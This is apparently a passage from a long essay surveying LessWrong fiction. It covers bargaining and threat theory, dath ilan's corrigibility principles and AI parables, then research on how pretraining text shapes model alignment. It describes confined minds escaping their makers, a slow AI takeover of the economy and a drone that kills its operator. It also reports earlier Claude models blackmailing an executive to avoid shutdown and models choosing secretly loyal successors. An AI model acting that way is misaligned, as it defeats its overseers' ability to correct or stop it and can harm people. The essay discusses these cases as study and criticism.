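| 6 | 6 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 7 | 5 | 85.6% | 5.99 | 4.28 |
| 8 | 4 | 74.8% | 5.98 | 2.99 |
| 11 | 1 | 54.2% | 5.96 | 0.54 |

A proposer who makes a greedy offer gets slightly less on average than one who makes a fair offer. The responder still gets something on average from bad offers, whereas the strict rule would give them nothing.

The children then play a two-person puzzle before dividing the chips, and sometimes one of them has to work much harder than the other, so they can sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer believes her extra work entitles her to 7 chips, and her partner believes it entitles her to 6. If both insisted on their own number, they would get nothing every time, but under the softer rule they reach a deal about six times in seven. Nobody is insulted by a refusal, because everyone knows that the other child is following the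 same algorithm. Some children offer an extra chip when they are unsure, and some partners accept the offer and give one back.

Players lose more when they disagree more about what is fair, as the last row of the table shows, so a shared idea of fairness helps. Project Lawful includes one candidate, the Shapley value, which gives each participant the average of what they add across every order in which the group could have formed. If neither of two players can earn anything alone, whoever joins second adds all twelve chips. Each player is second in half the orders, so each gets six.

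*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. Its author, who ran risk analytics at a financial technology company, told his boss before his annual review that his probability of staying would be 100% if he got the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for below average and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't watch the roll. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this would look like a nasty trick and permanently damage trust.

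Other commenters saw a deeper problem, which is that whoever commits first has the advantage. A proposer could reply that he had already committed to a miserly offer. And if publishing a rule gives the responder power, she could use it to demand more than half. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. That rule backfires because the proposer's best answer is to offer two-thirds of a $10 prize, which she accepts only 4/9 of the time, so she expects about $3. But a better-designed greedy rule would work on a proposer who always gives in.

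### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

Dath ilani also hold that rational agents ignore threats. Their standard decision theory is the one LessWrong calls functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent whom others can predict should choose its whole pattern of responses at once instead of judging each response separately. People who always refuse blackmail may suffer when somebody tries it anyway, but a blackmailer who can foresee the refusal has no reason to try.

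Keltham applies this with great confidence. He argues that you should fight someone who threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, even though an arm is worth more than shoes. One of Kwa's commenters first read the scene as a joke at Keltham's expense. On that reading, Keltham had grown up in a society that serious people had engineered to make this true, and he hadn't noticed that he was somewhere else. After reading much further, the commenter concluded that the authors meant it as a considered position, important to the plot, but still hadn't fully explained it.

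In July 2026, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* described an apparent conflict between the two lessons. Suppose you plan to keep $9 of $10 and offer $1. You mean no harm and just want more money. The other player says she will reject any offer below $5, leaving you both with nothing. She would be hurting herself to hurt you, and saying so helps her only if you give in. By the usual definition that is a threat, so why should you give in to it?

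Some replies separated legitimate consequences from illegitimate ones by what the surrounding society allows. By that test, "I'll call the police if you break in" is a warning and "I'll hit you unless you pay me" is a threat. Another commenter doubted that game theory alone could draw this line. The players' utilities have no common unit, as with the Superhappies' bargain, so when Alice proposes an even split of some apples, Bob can always answer that each apple counts double on his scale. The distinction has to come from an outside standard of fairness, and two sides can sincerely commit to different standards.

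The most practical reply dropped the absolute rule. Suppose a responder vows to refuse anything below $8 out of $10. A proposer who ignores her vow and offers $5 gets nothing. He could instead offer $8 with a probability just under 5/8 and $5 the rest of the time. She then expects just under $5, less than she would have had without the vow, and he gets about $1.25 on average. This still makes threats unprofitable, which is the reason for resisting them, but he no longer has to refuse every time.

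The thread's author also cited the end of the plot, where the distinction matters. Keltham comes to prefer destroying the universe to letting Hell go on. He expects that the gods might offer to fix Hell to stop him, but he must not plan around that, or his project becomes a threat that they would predictably ignore. He limits Carissa's influence over the project because she wants only to fix Hell, and the gods might treat it as her bluff. The plot illustrates the theory memorably, but the gods respond as predicted only because the authors wrote them that way.

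### Building a god in the Basement

Most dath ilani have never heard of artificial general intelligence. A few generations before the stories begin, the highest Keeper called the nine Legislators to a secret meeting, and the Representatives soon after. Civilization then slowed several technologies, accepted much more surveillance and moved about a fifth of its smartest people into secret work, with burnout or retirement as their cover stories. Schools still teach the relevant theory, but they present it as being about other subjects, such as hypothetical aliens.

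In dath ilan, one prediction market that Keepers take part in gives a 97% chance that the frozen dead will eventually be revived. Yudkowsky told a reader that this implies at least a 97% chance of solving alignment. Other readers pointed out that a careful civilization might revive people without ever building an aligned AI, and that if traders simply follow the Keepers, the market price reflects what the Keepers choose to make public more than it reflects independent judgment.

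The secret project is called the Basement of the World. Its researchers want to take their time, but they have worked out what they would build in an emergency, a limited AI called the Thing. *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022) reproduces the passage that lists sixteen principles for it. Most of them concern corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators.

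Taskishness means giving the Thing a job with limits on space, time, knowledge and effort. The example is an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. If a full cauldron is worth 1 and the broom is 99.9% sure it is full, raising this to 99.99% with another bucket is still worth 0.0009, so the broom keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Its makers should have told it that 99.9% was good enough. The same limits apply to every smaller step of the Thing's thinking, so it looks for ten examples or searches for five minutes and then stops.

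The Thing should also have low impact, changing little beyond what almost any sensible way of doing the job would change. This requirement is very hard to put into mathematics. A machine told to minimize its impact might freeze the universe, or it might cure a patient's cancer and then, to cancel the effects of the cure, make sure she dies.

Shutdownability requires an off switch on the Thing itself and on every plan and machine it produces. Otherwise, a broom with a switch could animate other brooms that have none.

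The least obvious principle is not to give an AI built in a hurry your true values, even if you could. If U measures everything you care about, a machine that maximizes U also has the information it needs to bring about the worst possible world. A single flipped sign would make it maximize −U, and a blackmailer could threaten it with whatever scores lowest on U. These dangers are much smaller for a machine whose knowledge is limited to cauldrons.

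The plot makes "almost the right values" frightening in a way that the list or a formula could not. Keltham wonders whether Pharasma, the goddess who runs Golarion's afterlives, began as a failed attempt to build a god with human values. He guesses that her makers' world punished the sale of souls because it was nearly always wicked there, and that Pharasma kept the rule but lost the reason for it. Asmodeus can therefore use soul-backed currency to send basically innocent people to Hell. Keltham would rather she were completely inhuman, because she would then have used her power to make odd shapes instead of hurting people.

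Yudkowsky wrote the list in an afternoon and, before publishing it, challenged LessWrong readers to write a better one. Someone had claimed that many people could have written his earlier list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe, and he wanted others to try. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected the contest to come down to taste. Kwa commented on Udell's post that he at first saw no clear winner among the lists by Yudkowsky, Jan Kulveit and John Wentworth. After talking to Yudkowsky, he thought Yudkowsky's list was "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still largely a matter of taste. Another reader was impressed enough by Kulveit's entry to write a longer version, *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*.

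Commenters also argued about the first principle, which requires the Thing to have no conscious experience. jacob_cannell thought that any AI built like a brain would have it anyway. Raemon replied that experience may depend on a system modelling itself, and that careful designers could perhaps leave self-modelling out.

Readers hardly need the story to understand the list. The person who posted *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* seems to have come across it on "some sort of fictional role-playing server" and liked it as an explanation of alignment. The fiction is sometimes a liability, because Yudkowsky can say his characters have solved a problem without supplying the solution. Dath ilan's researchers, for example, find it trivial to design a machine that lets you switch it off without manipulating you.

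### Does it have to be a novel?

Kwa proposed turning the useful parts into essays like the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts that had built the forum's audience. Kwa argued that Yudkowsky had learned things since 2009, but that chronic fatigue and bad-faith commenters had made glowfic the only form he could write without exhausting himself. Kwa expected few people to find the lessons there because Planecrash took well over a hundred hours to read, most of the teaching was in a small fraction of the words, and the sex and torture made it unsuitable for children and off-putting to some adults.

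The prose put some commenters off. One who loved *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* gave up on the first page of the thread, finding it stilted and dense with terminology. Another said the book's arguments for what seemed to be its lessons often made them more confident that the lessons were wrong. Fans have responded to the practical complaints by making e-book converters, a free audiobook with AI-generated voices and a companion podcast. They defend the length by saying that the lessons belong together and that readers have to watch characters they care about try the methods and sometimes fail. A reader who finished the book in 2025 thought that even a good summary had missed its tacit ideas, since much of the book works as a metaphor for creating AI.

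Critics of dath ilan itself have a stronger case. After the question-and-answer post, one reader complained that Yudkowsky kept saying, in effect, that dath ilani are better at economics and so the problem never came up. Another argued that cleverer people would still pursue the aims of their jobs, so a smarter drug regulator would catch more errors but smarter companies would hide them better. Defenders replied that many bad rules survive only because voters don't understand them. That may be true of some housing rules, but it doesn't explain how a society like ours could become like dath ilan. Dath ilan's average IQ is 143 in Earth terms, after generations of subsidies for clever people to have children. At least one admirer, who had taken dath ilan for a picture of what Earth could be, was sad to learn this. Dath ilan's hidden history adds to the problem, because it leaves out the period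 in which dath ilan must have escaped its own bad equilibria.

Project Lawful does provide some of the missing mechanisms, and it describes the voting system in enough detail to criticize. Kwa's essay project was less successful. He offered $300 to anyone whose glowfic-derived post earned 100 karma, the forum's measure of votes. One fan reported that their two posts partly inspired by Planecrash didn't get much engagement. Kwa later left the bounty open but said he was no longer excited, partly because he had seen little evidence that glowfic was making people more rational.

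## Short AI parables by other authors

A parable about AI usually starts from an assumption that sounds reasonable and follows its consequences in a small invented world until the assumption fails. Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message", from May 2008, is the forum's model for the form. It tests the assumption that a confined mind with very little data could not learn much about the world outside. In the story, humans much cleverer than us notice the stars flickering in a pattern, with a new instalment every ten years. They work out that their universe is a simulation and that its makers are slower and less clever than they are. By the time the makers suspect anything, the humans have escaped. The humans are in the position of an AI, so readers follow the whole story from the AI's side. The story has the second-highest score in *Parables & Fables*, LessWrong's index of such stories.

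Other authors have since used the same method on assumptions about markets, morality, happiness and wishes.

### An economy with nobody in it

"A Disneyland Without Children" (2023) is about the assumption that a growing economy must be good for somebody. The title is Nick Bostrom's phrase for a future full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

Two space travellers, Alice and Charlie, reach a planet where factories cover almost all the land. It has no lights and doesn't answer their radio. They are seeking help against the Blight, a region of dimming stars that is spreading towards their home at a third of the speed of light. Their rovers find assembly lines turning out jewellery, supersonic aircraft and purple plush animals. New cars go straight to recycling plants without anyone driving them.

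In a cave by the sea, a skeleton lies near a cabinet of recordings, including a video history of the planet. The video shows Newton's *Principia*, a moon landing and the words "I have a dream", so the dead planet is Earth and the travellers are the aliens. One reader missed this and complained that an alien world was unlikely to have had its own Einstein. The rest of the video is mostly headlines. Boards replace their executives with AI because automated companies earn 2.5 times the returns, and economic growth reaches 21% a year. A campaign to ban profit-maximizing AIs grows, but the top companies defeat new regulation in court. A government orders a raid on a company, but its largely automated police force doesn't carry it out. Farming companies move into businesses that use land more efficiently. People starve, and even the last speaker, who is immensely rich on paper, can't find food.

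Each AI pursues a measure of success, such as profit, that once went along with human welfare but gradually stops doing so, and no machine ever rebels. The forum's few realistic stories of AI disaster were about sudden takeovers, so the author wanted one about the kind of slow catastrophe that Paul Christiano had described in an essay.

In the best objection in the comments, a reader asked who buys all these products and, if the customers are other AIs, why they would pay for things they can't use. The same commenter thought that language models already understand what people mean by "maximize shareholder value" and wouldn't take it so literally. The author agreed that this exact scenario was unlikely, because it needs AIs strong enough to push humans out but not so strange that nothing recognizable survives. The author also pointed out that the AIs in the story write sensible emails, and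 that sensible language is little evidence of the overall effect of a system's actions.

That is a good answer about language, but it doesn't explain the toys. Companies could trade with one another indefinitely, but a profit-maximizer would stop making a plush animal that no customer wanted, so the story's most memorable image is also its weakest piece of economics. Another reader, who shares the story with left-leaning friends who doubt that AI could be powerful, found that some of them don't believe anyone could automate the authorities. The story is mostly about exploring the planet and covers the replacement of humans in a page of headlines, so the step that sceptics doubt gets the least support.

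### An AI that takes morality seriously

In *Moral Reality Check*, which Jessica Taylor posted as jessicata in November 2023, the assumption is that a truly moral AI would be safe.

Derek, a researcher at a fictional AI company, thinks its language model may contain some concept of ideal morality. The model learns by predicting human text, but it can't simulate people atom by atom. He reasons that the most efficient way to predict them may be to treat them as flawed versions of an ideal reasoner, which would require such a concept. Derek finds what look like the relevant concepts, strengthens them, and asks his sceptical colleague Janet to question the resulting model, SimplexAI-m.

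Janet raises the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. SimplexAI-m replies that goals may vary but some rules apply to every agent. It cites Immanuel Kant's test of acting only on rules you could want everyone to follow. Alice can't want everyone to steal, because property would then mean nothing and she would gain nothing by taking Bob's. Humans break such rules all the time, so a moral AI could treat them as defectors and limit their power. Without killing anyone, AIs could fairly outcompete people for work and buy up the land. People would then starve because they had failed to provide for one another.

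Janet finds this frighteningly persuasive. Derek trains a second model, SimplexAI-c, to criticize the first. It objects that Kant's test only checks whether an intention is consistent, so a consistent agent could still intend something horrible. It adds that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, and that a rich automated economy could cheaply pay everyone a basic income. It also argues that people should stand up for their own values when they negotiate, even if the AIs really were more moral than people. Janet is relieved until she notices that these criticisms don't form a rival theory. She and Derek go for a drink, while parts of the first model's reasoning are already running in the company's products.

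Several readers took the story as a warning against simply telling a powerful AI to be ethical, because we don't know exactly what we mean by "ethical" and a consistent version of ethics might leave out any concern for us. One of them also doubted Derek's theory, arguing that all the known arguments for a universal ethics are flawed, so there may be nothing for an AI to discover. Taylor replied to a similar doubt that the idea could matter even if false, because reasoners with limited computing power might still reach the conclusions it predicts.

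In a shorter exchange, one commenter worried that an AI's case for human extinction might be "so right" that most people would accept it. Someone replied that this only describes a persuasive argument, which need not be correct. Janet never finds a way to tell persuasive arguments from correct ones, and a second persuasive machine doesn't help her do so.

### Emma is looking forward to it

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In *What I did in the hedonium shockwave*, by ozymandias, a wave of it is crossing the galaxy and will reach Earth in ten days. The narrator is Emma, who is six and a half and has heard that everyone is going to be happy forever. She expects to get a mermaid toy that really works and to become a princess who trains Pokémon. Her father buys her a whole shelf of sweets because she won't live long enough to get diabetes. When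 she tells her mother her plans, her mother silently presses her forehead against Emma's for a long time, and Emma concludes that perhaps grown-ups don't like being Pokémon trainers.

The assumption here is that more happiness in the universe must be better for the people in it. Emma never learns what is wrong with this, but most readers work out from the adults that the wave will use her atoms to make something happy that isn't Emma. One commenter contrasted this with the Superhappies, who would at least have left people alive. The site's moderators selected the story for promotion, and one praised how accurately Emma describes what the adults are going through without understanding it.

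A surprising number of readers wanted the shockwave to come. One wrote that the story hadn't changed their intuition that a universe of continuous, perfect experience beats one full of separate people having wonderful lives, though they still opposed converting anyone by force. Others, drawing on Buddhism, thought Western readers overvalue personal identity. The best objection was that the story shows a painful stage on the way to hedonium but never the state that comes afterwards, so readers can't compare the two. On this view, the parents' terror is just evidence that people have survival instincts.

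Some of the disagreement was about the plot. One reader who welcomed the wave had assumed that Emma would survive it in some form. After learning that she probably wouldn't, the reader still preferred hedonium because there is so much intense suffering on Earth, but found the prospect much more bittersweet. The same reader also pointed out that, with our present understanding of consciousness, nobody could tell whether the approaching wave was made of bliss, agony or nothing at all, a problem that no one in the story mentions.

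### A machine that grants what people imagine

In "Positive Feedback Only" (May 2026), an alien species solves alignment on its second serious attempt. It builds a superintelligence that reads minds and makes reality match what thinking beings want. Its designers assume that anyone who pictures an outcome in detail wants it to happen. This is true of the aliens, who rarely imagine unpleasant things, but the machine then finds humans, who do.

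A researcher spends an afternoon imagining that her grant application will fail, and it fails. A driver has an unwanted thought about swerving into oncoming traffic, and the car behind him swerves. Later, someone finds that the effect is strongest when many people picture the same thing, and that the setting of a tabletop wargame works best. Within nine months the game's four hostile gods are real. Every warning about the gods makes them stronger, because its readers picture them. Nobody can explain the mistake to the machine, because it takes the explanation as another wish. People survive by training themselves to think only bland thoughts.

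The trap has a simple form in probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that people often picture things they don't want, and let E be any evidence for it, such as a crowd begging the machine to stop. Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the designers never considered H, then P(H) is zero and the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. A more intelligent machine would only get the same answer faster. If the designers had given H even a one-in-a-million chance, the machine could have corrected itself within days of meeting us. The story therefore depends on a machine that is brilliant at everything else but unable to revise its belief about H. An engineer could reasonably reply with the useful advice that designers should never assign a probability of zero.

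The author planned the story with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and chose what to keep. Claude wrote the text, and the author made the final edits. In 2023, one reader of "Moral Reality Check" had admired its imitation of GPT-4's prose and half expected to learn at the end that GPT-4 had written the AIs' lines.

### The request for AI fables

In March 2023, a fiction writer using the name Bard asked the forum for more stories like these. Bard wanted them to convey smaller ideas that would help readers reach their own conclusions. Bard disliked propaganda and didn't want fiction that told readers to support alignment research. People tend to imagine any mind as human, so Bard thought showing them an alien one would work better than telling them about it. Old tales of genies and golems already cover outer misalignment, in which a machine does exactly what we asked for but not what we wanted.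 Bard especially hoped for a fable about inner misalignment, in which a machine ends up with a different goal from the one its makers trained it to have.

One reader answered with a scene from a serial novel. Tom, a weak genie, gives a woman the sausage she asks for. Dick is stronger and takes her literally, so falling sausages bury cities until she tells him to read her mind and do what she would approve of. Harry is stronger still and sincerely helpful, but he grants only one wish, for the whole future of humanity, and every version she tries goes wrong. Then her host tells Tom to make himself as powerful as Harry, and Tom starts to grow. She learns that the expert system her host gave her is like Tom.

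Another commenter, who had written such stories before deep learning became the dominant approach to AI, now advised against them because they assume that we can give a superintelligence orders and have it obey them literally. Nobody knows how to give it any particular goal that would last as it became smarter, the commenter argued. The criticism also applies to "Positive Feedback Only", since the aliens succeed in giving their machine the objective they chose. A reply defended the older stories because they teach people how hard it is to word a wish, and because researchers may yet learn to give AIs particular goals.

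That reply also offered a fable from the US Air Force. Colonel Tucker Hamilton had described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. Hamilton first said this had happened in a simulation, but later explained that it was a thought experiment that nobody had run. The story is a clear example of the fictional evidence that Yudkowsky had warned about in 2007.

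Damon Sasi, who had helped develop the proposal, replied that he was considering a writing competition for that spring. He also wanted stories about people who work on a threat to the world while living among friends who find their worry odd. Readers linked to their own fiction. That September, Richard Ngo posted "The King and the Golem", a story close to what Bard had asked for, about a ruler deciding whether to trust a powerful servant made of clay. An animated version followed in 2024.

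### Language models read the stories too

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a model in training comes across writing about AI, including tales of a paperclip-maximizing machine called Clippy, and takes on Clippy's role. Whether models can adopt roles from such writing has since become a research question.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, before its developers turn it into an assistant. The team pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and varied only the text about AI in their training data. For some of them, about 1% of the text came from documents that other models had written about an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI chose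 well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The documents included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

The team then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model had to choose between building a successor that shares its developers' goals and building one that is secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

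| What the model read about AI | Dilemmas the added documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is fairly weak, because 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The fall to 9% is much clearer, and it carried over to dilemmas that the added documents didn't cover. Further training to make the models safe and helpful narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned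 AI also did better than the ordinary one after this further training, although adding such documents late in pretraining left a lasting increase in misalignment.

In a side experiment by Tice and colleagues, stories alone worked much less well than the targeted documents. The team tried classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. They suggest that most of the text in fiction describes scenery, plot and other characters, and that small models may not generalize from a kind act in a story to a decision about deceiving their developers. The targeted documents also resembled the test much more closely.

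Anthropic had better results with fiction. Its earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits that explanation. The team then trained a model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of plainly fictional stories about AIs acting well. The model misbehaved considerably less in the tests, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

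The Next Web put this suspicion in a headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The experiments support the weaker claim that a model's reading affects its behaviour. Good stories could improve that behaviour even if bad stories about AI didn't cause the original problem. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Claude could have learned the same behaviour from a story about an employee who doesn't want to be fired. Kutasov and colleagues also found a more efficient remedy than fiction. They cut misbehaviour to almost nothing by training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical dilemmas and explains its reasons.

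Neither team tested LessWrong's fiction. Tice and colleagues filtered out technical papers, news and science fiction about AI together, so their results can't isolate the effect of stories. A 5,000-word parable is roughly 7,000 tokens, and nearly 800,000 such parables would equal the documents the team added to each model's training data. Anthropic's 14 million tokens equal only about 2,000 parables, but its researchers trained the model on them together, whereas the forum's stories are scattered through much more text.

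Many of the stories that helped also show an AI considering something harmful and deciding against it, whereas in most of the parables the AI does the harmful thing and the author expects the reader to see why it was wrong. It is still unknown whether a model learns the behaviour or the criticism from such a story. For authors who worry about this, the most relevant result may be from Tice and colleagues. Misaligned choices fell to 4% when they removed most of the existing writing about AI and added their good examples, compared with 9% when they only added the examples.
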